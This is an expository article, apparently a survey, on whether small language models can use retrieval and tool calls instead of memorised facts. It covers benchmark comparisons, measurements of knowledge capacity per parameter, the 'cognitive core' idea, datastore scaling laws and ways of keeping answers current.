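# Retrieval and tool use in place of memorised facts in small language models

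## The proposal: a small model that looks facts up

A language model can answer a factual question from what it memorised in training, or it can first retrieve a document that contains the answer. Retrieval appeals most to people who build small models, because a small model can store few facts, and none from after its training.

The Portuguese footballer Bernardo Silva spent years at Manchester City, then agreed a two-year contract with Real Madrid in June 2026, according to The 42's *Bernardo Silva agrees two-year deal with Real Madrid after leaving Man City* (2026). Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) included the question "Which club does Bernardo Silva play for?" among their test cases in *Retrieved but Not Read*. They collected 225 facts that had changed after 16 February 2026, later than any training date the models' makers reported, and tested several models on them. The smallest was Qwen3-8B,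 which the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2025.

Closed-book, without any documents or tools, Qwen3-8B has no information about the transfer. It can name Manchester City, guess another club or decline to answer. Walters and colleagues measured closed-book performance with paired statements, one giving the current value and one the old value, and asked whether each was accurate. When it answered, Qwen3-8B was right 58.4% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

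The model can look facts up in a snapshot, a dated copy of a document collection kept locally, such as a download of the whole of Wikipedia. Whether its answer is correct can depend on the date of the copy. In a snapshot from May 2026, Silva is still a Manchester City player, so a model that reads his page perfectly gives the wrong club. With a snapshot from August, the same model answers Real Madrid, which is correct.

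Live search means querying a current web search engine and opening the pages it returns. Walters and colleagues approximated this by collecting ten Brave Search results per fact, making sure that one was a page with the right answer, and giving every model the same ten. Qwen3-8B answered 85.8% of open questions correctly with these results, again excluding refusals. Search results are messier than a single good page. For 34 of the 47 sports facts, the short excerpts under the links contained the current club, and for 33 they contained the former one, so at least 20 result lists contained both. Qwen3-8B relied on the excerpts without opening any page in 76% of its searches.

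### Terms

The "8B" in Qwen3-8B stands for 8 billion parameters. UNM's *AI Literacy Faculty Fellows*, a university teaching page, defines a parameter as a single number, typically 16 or 32 bits long, that starts out random and changes during training. Together, the parameters make up the model's weights. Models read and write text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and most of training consists of adjusting the parameters to better predict the next token. The context window is the number of tokens a model can take into account at one time.

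According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Researchers Care About Small Language Models?*, there is no consensus on what counts as small, but new small models have at most around 10 billion parameters. Here, "small" means up to about 8 billion parameters, a size that runs on a laptop, a phone or one modest graphics card.

Parametric knowledge is what a model can reproduce from its weights alone. According to *Co-LMLM* (2026), models store this knowledge implicitly and recall it as they generate text. The weights therefore contain no labelled entry for Silva's club that an engineer could overwrite. The knowledge cutoff is the date after which the training data contains little or nothing.

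Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, means fetching passages for a question and placing them in the model's input before it answers. Sunil, V and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation*, lay out a standard version. Ahead of time, an encoder turns each document into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stores the vectors in an index. When a question arrives, an encoder turns that into a vector too, and a retriever picks the few documents whose vectors match it best. The language model then receives the question and the documents together. In symbols, a closed-book model with parameters $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$ with probability $P_\theta(y \mid x)$. With a set $D$ of retrieved documents, the probability becomes

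$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{d \in D} P(y \mid x, d)\, P(d \mid x)$$

Here $P(d \mid x)$ is the weight that the retriever gives to document $d$, and $P(y \mid x, d)$ is the probability that the model produces $y$ given $x$ and $d$. If every retrieved page is about Silva's years in Manchester, the answer "Real Madrid" has a low probability in every term of the sum, so its total probability is low however the pages are weighted. Sunil and colleagues give a step-by-step procedure that is simpler than the formula. It joins the question and documents into one input and generates once.

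That procedure does a lookup whether or not the model needs one. With a tool call, the model decides whether to look something up. It writes the name of a function and its inputs in a set format, and a program called the harness runs the function and returns the result. The harness also manages the context window and ends the task. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) assigns the harness the work of storing information, keeping it up to date and filtering it for relevance, and leaves interpretation to the model.

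A hobbyist's set-up from November 2026 has all these parts. In *Small skills, small models, and big services*, k33g (2026) runs Qwen3.5 4B, which takes up 2.7 GB on disk, with a single working tool that downloads a web page and converts it to plain text. For a press review, the model calls the tool on a search engine's results page. For questions about WebAssembly, a programming technology, it picks from a fixed list of trusted pages. k33g had to tell the model in its standing instructions that its own knowledge was months or years old and that it must never answer a question about news from memory, because a small model otherwise answers confidently with stale or invented information, k33g reports. With this instruction in place, a request for solar energy news took one search and about a minute. Every link was real, although the ones k33g prints lead to news sites' solar sections rather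 than to particular stories.

A search agent goes further by issuing queries, reading results and deciding what to do next over many steps. In the test harness from *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026), a model can at each step search, visit a page from the results, or finish and answer, with a limit of five searches and five visits per question.

### Three claims

The case for small models that look facts up combines three claims, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

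1. Parity: a small model with retrieval answers factual questions as well as a larger model without it.
2. Currency: the small model stays current without retraining, as long as someone keeps its documents current.
3. Separation: developers can remove factual knowledge from a model's weights without loss of reasoning.

Two sets of tests from 2026 disagree on whether a small model can match larger ones, though both used Qwen3-8B as the small model. Zhang and colleagues wrote questions from news stories of November and December 2025 and compared Qwen3-8B with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, among others. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, took questions about fast-changing facts from three existing collections, and the strongest model they tested was GPT-5.4.

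| Questions | Qwen3-8B closed-book | Qwen3-8B with search | Larger model closed-book | Larger model with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News of late 2025 | 3.5% | 49.5% | 21.5% | 74.0% |
| Fast-changing facts | 11.8% | 16.0% | 48.6% | 70.1% |

The small model with search beats the larger one without it by 28 points on the news questions, but loses by more than 32 on the fast-changing facts. Differences between the questions probably explain much of this gap. Hardly any model of any size could have memorised the news of late 2025, and Zhang and colleagues found that some of the correct closed-book answers were inferences. For instance, several large models inferred that the US agency that had struck a Venezuelan dock was likely the CIA. The questions Hu and colleagues used are easier to answer from memory, and GPT-5.4 scored 69.4% closed-book on the easiest collection. They are also harder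 to answer by searching, because the results mix versions of the same fact from different dates, and Qwen3-8B gained only about four points from search. Parity therefore looks plausible when the large model's memory doesn't help and the answer is easy to find, but doubtful otherwise.

A small model's size also doesn't determine whether search brings it level with a large one. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with as many parameters as Qwen3-8B, scored 11.0% on the news questions with search, less than GPT-5.2 scored closed-book. Comparing a small model with search to a large one without it is uneven, because the large model can be given search too. In both rows of the table, the larger model with search is far ahead. Parity can show that documents may stand in for stored facts, but whether the small model is the better choice depends on price, privacy and where it has to run.

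The claim that retrieval keeps a small model up to date has firmer support at this stage. In the tests by Walters and colleagues, Qwen3-8B scored 85.8% on facts that had all changed after its training, without any update to its weights. *LiveSearchBench* (2025) also supports the claim, for models with 3 billion parameters or more. Retrieval brought only moderate gains on facts from 2021, many of which the models had already stored, and much larger relative gains on facts from 2025.

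None of these results is evidence for or against separating reasoning from memorised facts, because Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B still have whatever facts they picked up in training. An ordinary small model with a search engine would work as well as it does now even if separation turned out to be impossible. And a model with its facts removed might reason very well but still answer badly because its retriever keeps fetching the wrong pages.

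### Earlier retrieval models: a short history

Researchers were working towards parity and currency years before anyone proposed separation in its present form. In 2020 Guu and colleagues at Google published REALM, which brought retrieval into pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from raw text. Its retriever was trained to select passages that helped the model fill in missing words. RAG, published the same year by Lewis and colleagues at Facebook AI, joined a retriever to a model that writes free text, and gave the approach its name. In 2022 RETRO, by Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, enlarged the datastore, the indexed collection that a system fetches passages from, to trillions of tokens. Atlas, published the same year by Izacard and colleagues at Meta, added the ability to learn a new task from a few dozen examples.

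All four systems drew on a fixed collection. WebGPT, which OpenAI published at the end of 2021, searched the web instead. It learned from people's demonstrations of how to search and browse in a text-only browser, and from human ratings of its answers. Toolformer, from Meta in 2023, trained a model to decide when to look something up. The model inserted trial tool calls into ordinary text, and its developers then trained it on the calls that made the words after them easier to predict.

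### The cognitive core

The idea of separating reasoning from memorised facts became popular in 2025, through blog posts and an interview more than through experiments. On 4 June, the essay *A Technique of Pure Reason* (2025) predicted that developers would move from knowledgeable, articulate chatbots to a "pure-reasoner model" that was weaker on facts, relatively stronger at reasoning, and reliant on tools for the rest. The essay also appeared on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI.

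*A Technique of Pure Reason* argues mainly that storing facts in a language model is wasteful. Stored facts probably take up most of the model's parameters, parameters drive the cost of training and running it, and retrieval can supply nearly the same facts for less. According to the paper, models keep growing because each sentence of training text rewards memorising and reasoning at once. It concedes that the main obstacle is that nobody knows how to reward only the reasoning, and offers candidate solutions without committing to one. Among them is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one and might acquire its reasoning without its facts. A commenter suggested a more direct method, which is to supply the relevant facts alongside every training text so that training no longer rewards the model for storing them. Another pointed out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's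 chief executive, had just described a similar ideal in a talk, a very small and fast model with superhuman reasoning, a huge context and access to a great many tools.

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and early member of OpenAI, gave the idea its lasting name a few weeks later. In a post that Blockchain.News' *The Race for LLM Cognitive Core* dates to 27 June 2025, he described a race to build a "cognitive core", a model of a few billion parameters that gives up encyclopedic knowledge for capability and runs all the time, by default, on every personal computer. In July 2024, he had argued that models had to get larger before they could get smaller, because training text mixes demonstrations of thinking with facts and he expected that large models would be needed to rewrite it in a cleaner form.

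Karpathy gave his reasons in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He said that pre-training does two unrelated things: it gives the model knowledge and makes it intelligent. He suspects that the knowledge does harm, because models rely on it and do badly on anything unlike the internet text they were trained on. He had seen this in his own programming, where coding models kept trying to put back a standard component that he had deliberately left out. People's poor memory, he argued, forces them to look for general patterns. He described a model's knowledge in its weights as a "hazy recollection" of the training text, whereas anything in the context window is directly accessible, like working memory. A model therefore answers questions about a book much better when the chapter is in its context window.

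The claim that stored facts get in the way of reasoning goes further than the claim that storing them is wasteful. A developer with enough money could accept the waste, but if stored facts also hinder reasoning, even the largest models should hold fewer of them. Karpathy based the stronger claim on intuition and experience and offered no measurements.

Karpathy guessed that a very good cognitive core might need about a billion parameters. Such a model would store few facts, but it would recognise when it lacked one and look it up. Patel thought the figure surprisingly high, given how quickly models had been shrinking, and Karpathy replied only that a model should need at least a billion "knobs" to do something interesting. He also would not separate reasoning from facts completely, because a model that looked up everything could not think in its head. He would keep "some basic curriculum"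 and drop the esoteric facts. His proposal is therefore milder than the third claim, and harder to test until someone specifies the curriculum. In *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, Goedecke restates the idea as a model of 3 billion parameters or fewer that devotes all of them to looking things up and reasoning, but he doubts that reasoning can do without stored facts. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* raises the same doubt.

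Researchers have since begun to build versions of this idea, which differ in how much knowledge they remove from the model's weights. The model in *Co-LMLM* learns during pre-training to fetch facts from an external index, so fewer of them enter its weights. *Evolve* (2026) leaves the weights unchanged and instructs an ordinary small model to suppress the knowledge stored in them and back every claim with a section from an external store. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) uses the phrase "cognitive core" for a small reasoning model that works on a problem by itself and queries another model when it lacks a piece of knowledge. The other model receives the query but not the problem. For a small model with 8 billion parameters, the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 34.2% to 51.8%.

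## How many facts fit in a small model, and what a datastore adds

The benefit of moving facts out of a model's weights depends partly on how much space they take up. Researchers measure this in bits. One bit distinguishes between two equally likely possibilities, so recording one of $m$ equally likely values takes $\log_2 m$ bits. For example, a founding year between 1500 and 2025 takes about 9 bits. To measure how many bits a model can store, researchers train it on data whose information content they know exactly, then calculate how much of that information it has retained.

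### Bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used biographies of imaginary people. They gave each person a birth date, a birth city, a university, a field of study and an employer, all drawn at random, and turned these into a short paragraph of English. A model cannot infer random values, so it has to store them. With one more bit for the person's pronoun, they come to 47.6 bits per person. The birth date alone accounts for 16, because there are 67,200 possible dates. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters from scratch on 10,000 to 10 million of these people, then checked what probability each model gave to the correct values. Leaving out the names, which they also count, the calculation for $n$ people and a model with $N$ parameters is

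$$\text{bits per parameter} = \frac{n\,(47.6 - u)}{N}$$

Here $u$ is the average uncertainty, in bits, that remains about a person after training. It is zero if the model predicts every value correctly with full confidence, and 47.6 if it can only guess.

When the training text repeated each fact 1,000 times in varied wording, the best models stored slightly more than 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. Depth, width and architecture hardly mattered. The models could also use the stored facts to answer questions, not just recite the biographies. Compressing the finished weights from 16 bits each to 8 barely reduced the amount of knowledge stored, but compressing them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. That matters for small models because people often compress them to fit on a laptop. The copy of Qwen3.5 4B in the hobbyist's set-up described earlier takes up 2.7 GB, or between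 5 and 6 bits per parameter. But Allen-Zhu and Li tried only one compression method, and others may lose less.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on strings of random tokens instead of facts. They measured storage by compression. If the strings can be encoded in fewer bits with the trained model than without it, the bits saved must be in its weights. By this measure, GPT-style models hold about 3.6 bits per parameter. The average was 3.51 with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights, so doubling the precision increased capacity by less than a tenth.

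The two figures differ at least partly because Morris and colleagues count everything the model retains about the text, while Allen-Zhu and Li count only the facts and leave out the capacity used for the sentences around them. The 2-bit figure is more useful for factual recall, but it is still generous because it applies to training text that contains little besides facts and repeats each one 1,000 times.

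At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 360 million parameters can hold 720 million bits. That is 3 bits for each of the 240 million facts that *Co-LMLM* draws from Wikipedia, enough to pick one of eight equally likely values. If every fact needed 9 bits, as a founding year does, the model could store at most a third of them, and would have no capacity left for anything else. A model with 8 billion parameters, at the top of the small range, can hold 16 billion bits, or about 67 per fact, so in principle it has room for all of them. Allen-Zhu and Li similarly estimate that 7 billion parameters could hold more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

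All these estimates assume that storage grows in proportion to model size. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues questioned this in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* (October 2026). They trained models on random triples with the same form as "Paris, capital of, France" and looked for the narrowest one-layer model that could recall every triple. A model's width is how many numbers it uses to represent each token. Between 45 and 49,920 facts, the width needed grew with the logarithm of the number of facts, so doubling the facts added about two to the width. For 49,920 facts, a width of 19 was enough, and the model's one layer had just 4,617 parameters.

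These parameter counts leave out the embedding table, which holds one row of numbers for each token. In this experiment every entity was its own token, so the table grew with the number of facts, and in the largest model it made up 99% of all parameters. When Basareh and colleagues included the table, storage levelled off at 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter, very close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure. The proportional relation therefore still holds for a model's total size. It is an open question whether the logarithmic relation holds for ordinary language models, which have a fixed vocabulary and spell most names with several tokens, because Basareh and colleagues did not test that case.

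Their work does show that careless training can make capacity look smaller than it is. They trained each model on each fact up to 40,000 times and searched widely for good training settings. When they tuned only two of those settings, the number of parameters needed (without the table) grew faster than the number of facts. They also found that patterns save space. If a relation works in both directions, as between siblings, a model can store one fact and derive the other. Many real facts have such patterns, so a real fact often takes less space than a calculation for random values suggests.

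### Why rare facts go first

Even if 8 billion parameters have room for all those Wikipedia facts, models of this size miss many of them, mainly because training does not fill the space evenly. Training reduces the total prediction error over all the text, so a fact that appears a million times changes the weights far more often than one that appears ten times. Long-tail facts, those that appear rarely in training text, are therefore learned less well.

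Allen-Zhu and Li found that storage fell from 2 bits per parameter to 1 when models saw each fact 100 times instead of 1,000. They then added seven tokens of junk, text with nothing worth remembering, for every useful token. For facts that appeared 100 times, this cut capacity by a further factor of 20. Showing each fact 1,000 times amid the junk made up for most of this loss, leaving capacity only 1.3 times smaller than with 100 appearances and no junk. Web text contains a great deal of such junk, so ordinary pre-training resembles the mixed condition more than the clean one. With the 20-fold loss, the 360-million-parameter model in the calculation above would keep 18 million bits, enough for 2 million founding years. Putting a special token in front of all the useful text reduced the loss to a factor of 2. Real training text could carry a similar mark, such as "wikipedia.org" at the start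 of every Wikipedia article.

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) tested whether the same limits show up in real models. He wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity and kept 1,311 after removing ambiguous ones. The easiest level contains questions that a model with half a billion parameters answered correctly. The next contains those it missed but a model with 7 billion parameters got right, and so on up to the largest models available. Some of the hardest questions require the model to name the subfield of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations, along with one of that person's papers, systems, institutions or co-authors.

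Across 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose by about 15.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. On the fitted line, a model with 360 million parameters would answer about 17% of the questions correctly, and one with 8 billion about 39%. Size made the most difference at the middle levels. At the third level, models with fewer than a billion parameters scored close to zero, while the largest reached 97%. Bojie Li's explanation is that each model has stored the facts that appear more often than some threshold, which is lower for larger models. Because there are so many rare facts, each further reduction in the threshold takes a much larger model.

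Among 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, factual accuracy at a given size rose by only 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Earlier research had found that the model size needed for a given score on reasoning benchmarks halves about every three and a half months. If factual recall had improved at that rate, accuracy would have risen by 1.29 points a month. Letting models reason at length before answering added only 2.3 points on average across 30 pairs of models. Better training methods should keep improving small models' reasoning, but there is little sign that they will give these models many more facts, so the case for retrieval is strong.

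Part of the link between score and model size comes from how the test was built. Bojie Li sorted the questions by which sizes of model could answer them, and dropped about 15% because a larger model had failed where a smaller one succeeded. Refusals might flatten the trend over time, though this selection would not obviously do so. "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer, and Bojie Li suspects that some recent proprietary models score lower than their predecessors because they refuse more often. If newer open-weight models also refuse more often, some may know more than their scores suggest.

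### Recall through a tool

Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, proved that the limit applies to recall from weights but not to recall through a tool. Their facts, like those in the biographies, consist of a name, an attribute and a value. Suppose there are $n$ names, and attribute $a$ can take $|V_a|$ different values. A model that can learn any possible assignment of values to names from its weights alone needs a number of parameters $N$ of at least

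$$N \ge \frac{n}{b} \sum_{a} \log_2 |V_a|$$

where $b$ is the number of bits in each parameter. The proof is a matter of counting. A model with $N$ parameters of $b$ bits each can be in at most $2^{bN}$ different states. Each possible set of facts needs a state of its own, because a single state cannot give two different answers to the same question. The number of states must therefore be at least the number of possible sets of facts, and taking logarithms gives the formula. Houliston and colleagues point out that $b$ should in practice be about 2, the measured capacity, and not the 16 or so bits that a parameter takes up in memory.

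For recall through a tool, they describe a transformer (the standard design for language models) that can answer questions about any number of names. It recognises which attribute the question is about, writes the matching database query, copies the name into it, and copies the returned value into the answer. The transformer needs at most eight layers, and its number of parameters grows at most with the square of the number of attributes, regardless of how many names or values there are. Adding a person therefore requires only a new database row, though adding a new attribute may require a larger model.

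The proof depends on several assumptions:

- Questions and answers follow fixed templates and stay below a maximum length.
- The wording of a question identifies its attribute without ambiguity.
- The database contains every fact and returns the right value for every well-formed query.
- Suitable weights only have to exist. The theorem does not establish that training would find them.

The assumption about the database ignores most of what makes retrieval difficult, because real search results can be outdated, off topic or contradictory. The limit on how many facts the weights can hold describes the worst case, in which no fact helps predict another. When Houliston and colleagues made members of the same family share a birthplace, address and occupation, models needed fewer parameters to memorise the data.

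The experiments matched the theory fairly well. Very small models trained from scratch needed about 8 more parameters for each additional fact they had to memorise. That works out to roughly 1 bit per parameter, half of what Allen-Zhu and Li measured under better conditions. When the models could query a database, the number of parameters needed stopped growing at about 1,000 facts. Below that point, the models memorised the facts even though they had the tool, and did badly when given a new database. They learned the general procedure only when given a larger variety of facts.

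Houliston and colleagues also taught new facts to existing models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters. Memorising up to 50,000 facts lowered the models' scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, with the largest drops in the smaller models. Learning to query the database took fewer than 20 training steps and left the scores almost unchanged. So a small model that memorises more facts may lose some of its other abilities.

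### Training text against datastore text

In practice, a datastore usually holds ordinary text, and developers have to decide how much text to train on and how much to put in the index. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, trained six sizes of model from scratch, from 30 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They built datastores of different sizes from the same collection, using either text the model had never seen or text it had already trained on. For each question, the model received the five best-matching passages. Nine benchmarks tested the results, and a single formula, fitted to each benchmark separately, describes them:

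$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + L_0 - \frac{C}{N^{\delta}} \left(\frac{10N}{D}\right)^{\zeta} \log(1 + \eta R)$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $L$ | Loss, which is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability |
| $N$ | Number of parameters, in billions |
| $D$ | Tokens of pre-training text, in billions |
| $R$ | Tokens in the datastore, in billions |
| $A$, $\alpha$ | How much loss is due to limited model size, and how fast it shrinks as the model grows |
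| $B$, $\beta$ | The same for limited training text |
| $L_0$ | Loss that remains however large the model and its training text |
| $C$ | Overall size of the gain from retrieval |
| $\delta$ | Effect of model size on that gain; if positive, smaller models gain more |
| $\zeta$ | Effect of training tokens per parameter; if positive, lightly trained models gain more |
| $\eta$ | How early the gain sets in as the datastore grows |

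The first three terms give the loss without retrieval and follow an established pattern for language models. The last term is the reduction in loss from retrieval, which is zero without a datastore. Singh and colleagues found both $\delta$ and $\zeta$ to be positive on seven of the nine benchmarks; both would be zero if retrieval helped every model equally. On Natural Questions, a collection of real search-engine queries, $\delta$ is about 0.6, so retrieval would reduce the loss by about four times as much for a model with a tenth of the parameters, the same training per parameter and the same datastore. The formula's average error was 6.3% on results it had not been fitted to, or 11% when those results came from a model size left out of the fit.

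Most of the gain came from small datastores. With one datastore token per parameter, models reached a median of 91% of the largest gain that Singh and colleagues observed in tests of up to 20 tokens per parameter. For a model with 3 billion parameters, one token per parameter is 3 billion tokens, about the size of a Wikipedia collection.

For models with 728 million parameters or more, retrieving from text they had already trained on preserved 72 to 92% of the gain from unseen text. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's findings on repetition. A model that has read a fact only a few times has probably not stored it reliably, so it still benefits from retrieving the passage. Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, report a similar effect for a Llama 3.1 model on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects. Retrieval from text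 that probably overlapped heavily with the model's training data improved its score by the same amount as 3.56 times the training compute would have. Singh and colleagues found that unseen text had its largest advantage for lightly trained models and almost none for the most heavily trained.

The models in this study had much less training than the small models people use. The 3-billion-parameter model was trained on at most 25 tokens per parameter, and no model was trained on more than about 150. Morris and colleagues mention an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, almost 1,900 per parameter. The formula gives a smaller gain for heavily trained models on most benchmarks, but nobody has checked whether it holds for models trained on that many tokens per parameter.

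### Likelihood and accuracy

Retrieval raised the probability of the correct answer more for smaller models, but it improved accuracy more for larger and more heavily trained ones. When Singh and colleagues fitted the same formula to the share of wrong answers on the six multiple-choice benchmarks, both $\delta$ and $\zeta$ were negative every time.

An example with invented numbers shows how both can be true. A small model gives the correct answer a probability of 1% and a wrong one 3%. A passage on the right topic raises these to 5% and 15%. The correct answer is now five times as likely, a large improvement in loss, but the model still outputs the wrong one. A larger model starts at 30% for the correct answer and 35% for the wrong one, and the passage moves them to 40% and 30%. The correct answer is only a third more likely, but the model now answers correctly.

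Singh and colleagues located the reversal with an intermediate measure, the probability of the correct answer relative to the other choices. On most of the benchmarks, the larger models already gained more by this measure. The reversal therefore appears when the model weighs the choices against each other, before it picks one. A likely explanation is that almost any relevant passage makes the words of the right answer more probable, but only a fairly capable model can tell which choice the passage supports. Smaller models also start from lower probabilities, so they have more room to improve. The experiments do not separate these two explanations.

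The study's accuracy results, which matter most to someone asking a question, give little support to the idea that a small model with retrieval can match a larger one. On Natural Questions and SimpleQA, two sets of short factual questions without answer choices, the share of exactly correct answers hardly changed with the size of the model or the datastore. One reason was that the retriever often returned passages that were on the right topic but didn't contain the answer, as Singh and colleagues found when they inspected them. When a passage did contain a date or number, it could help a great deal. Asked when anyone was last on the moon, one model answered "200 years ago" without retrieval and 1972 with it. Search queries that included the correct answer, which no real user could write, led to better passages and somewhat better scores.

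### A trillion-token datastore

An earlier study seems to contradict the finding that a small datastore provides most of the benefit. In *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, Shao, He and colleagues (2024) built a datastore of 1.4 trillion tokens from web pages, books, scientific papers, encyclopedias, code and other sources. Performance on several tasks kept improving as the datastore grew, with no obvious saturation. With fewer than 100 billion of these tokens, Llama 2 7B beat the closed-book scores of both Llama 2 13B and the newer Llama 3 8B on two sets of factual questions, Natural Questions and TriviaQA.

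The horizontal axis explains much of the contradiction. Shao and colleagues plotted datastore size on a logarithmic scale, where each step to the right multiplies the size by the same factor. The retrieval term in the formula of Singh and colleagues also grows with the logarithm of $R$, so on such a plot it rises in an almost straight line even though each additional token contributes less. For a model with a billion parameters, the fitted curve attributes 82% of the gain from a 20-billion-token datastore to the first billion tokens. After that, each doubling adds only about 5% of what the first billion achieved. The exact shape of the curve is uncertain, because the measured gains were even more concentrated at the start and $\eta$ reached the upper limit that Singh and colleagues had set for it.

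Shao and colleagues also went much further. Their full datastore had 200 tokens for every parameter of Llama 2 7B, ten times the highest ratio in the other study. If the formula held at that scale, going from 7 billion tokens to 1.4 trillion would increase the gain by about a third at most. Their own scores for Llama 2 7B allow a rough comparison, since the Wikipedia copy they tested separately has fewer than 5 billion tokens, less than one per parameter:

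| Test | Closed-book | With Wikipedia | With all 1.4 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.1 | 72.6 | 77.0 |
| Natural Questions | 26.6 | 34.6 | 34.6 |
| MMLU | 45.8 | 48.3 | 49.3 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 36.6 | 38.5 | 39.4 |

Wikipedia alone accounts for two thirds of the gain on TriviaQA and the whole gain on Natural Questions. The reference answers for Natural Questions come from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, the same copy Shao and colleagues used, so the rest of the datastore had little to add. The answers to TriviaQA come from Wikipedia and the wider web, and the additional text raised the score by another 4.4 points. What the documents cover can therefore matter more than how many there are. A random sample of web text, like the datastores of Singh and colleagues, may need to be very large to contain a particular rare fact, and a measure based mainly on the probability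 of the correct answer can level off long before the sample is that large.

In both studies, a model's ability limited how much retrieval helped on harder questions. Shao and colleagues compared Pythia, an older and more lightly trained model family, with OLMo, which had more and better training data. Retrieval helped both on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, where the answer can usually be copied from a passage. On MMLU and MedQA, which require more reasoning, retrieval helped OLMo but left Pythia close to random guessing, even at 12 billion parameters. On these two tests, a smaller Llama model never beat a larger one, even with a larger datastore.

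## Keeping answers current by changing documents instead of weights

Developers can keep a small model's answers current by updating its weights or the documents it reads. Either way, they have to keep making updates, because facts in the weights start to go out of date when the training data ends, and sometimes earlier.

### Stated and effective cutoffs

Many developers publish a single knowledge cutoff for each model, but a model's knowledge of different sources can end at different dates. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) define the effective cutoff for a source as the date that the model's knowledge of it reflects. They found that this date differed drastically from the stated cutoff for a variety of models, especially newer ones. In their example, someone asks for tax advice from a model with a stated cutoff of 2023, without realising that its knowledge of the tax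 code dates from 2022.

They found two causes: developers remove duplicate pages imperfectly, and new copies of the web contain a lot of old material. Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that supplies much of the training text, repeatedly visits many of the same pages. In the crawls from March 2024 to June 2025 that Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) used in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, only 30 to 40% of the web addresses had never appeared in an earlier crawl.

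Even a fully up-to-date crawl would contain more outdated facts than current ones. Bernardo Silva played for Manchester City for years, and each season produced match reports, interviews and statistics that name the club. If a model were trained on text up to August 2026, only a few weeks' worth of that text would place him at Real Madrid. Training favours facts that appear often, so the model may still give Manchester City as his club, even though he transferred before its cutoff.

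*LLMLagBench* (2025) estimates models' knowledge cutoffs from breaks in their performance on dated questions. Anthropic states a cutoff of January 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4, but the test found breaks at February 2023 and December 2024, which suggests that the model's knowledge becomes sparser well before it ends. Asked for its own cutoff, the model answered April 2024. Claude 3 Haiku's answer of 2021 was further off, as Anthropic states August 2023 and the test found January 2023.

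According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a model may know about events up to a few months after its stated cutoff, and only its release date is a strict upper limit. A test question about an event shortly after the cutoff may therefore still test memory.

### New, changed and retracted facts

Updates can involve new, changed or retracted facts, and some are harder to make in the weights than others. The result of an election held after training is a new fact. PayPal's chief executive is a changed fact, because Enrique Lores replaced Alex Chriss in March 2026. A refund policy that a company withdraws without replacing is a retracted fact.

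| Change | In the weights | In an index |
|---|---|---|
| New fact | The model has to learn a new association | Add a document |
| Changed fact | The new association has to become stronger than the old one | Replace the document |
| Retracted fact | The old association has to weaken, with no new answer to take its place | Delete the document |

Updating an index takes little computation. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) splits each document into 1,000-token chunks that overlap by 300 tokens, and uses an encoder to turn each chunk into a vector. A page of 5,000 tokens gives seven chunks, so replacing the page means deleting seven old vectors and running the encoder seven times. The language model's weights don't change, so it can't lose any of its abilities.

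Updating answers by changing documents only works if the maintainer finds every document that contains the old fact. Deleting a document also does not change what the model learned in training. If the refund policy was in the training text, the model may go on describing it after the company has removed it from the index. Models like Co-LMLM are meant to reduce this problem by keeping fewer facts in their weights.

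### Continued pretraining

Continued pretraining resumes a model's original training with newer text. For a text with the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, it adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

so that each token becomes more probable given the ones before it. Nothing in this loss singles out the words that carry a new fact or protects the facts already stored.

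Öncel and colleagues report the most encouraging measurements for small models. They trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on educational web pages from after each model's cutoff, then tested them with questions drawn from daily news. Their smaller collection of pages held about 6 billion tokens. The table shows the changes in the models' answers to true-or-false questions about events after the cutoff, as percentages of all these questions.

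| Model | Wrong before, right after | Right before, wrong after | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 7B | 25.3 | 13.1 | +12.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 20.6 | 15.6 | +5.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.1 | 13.2 | +4.9 |
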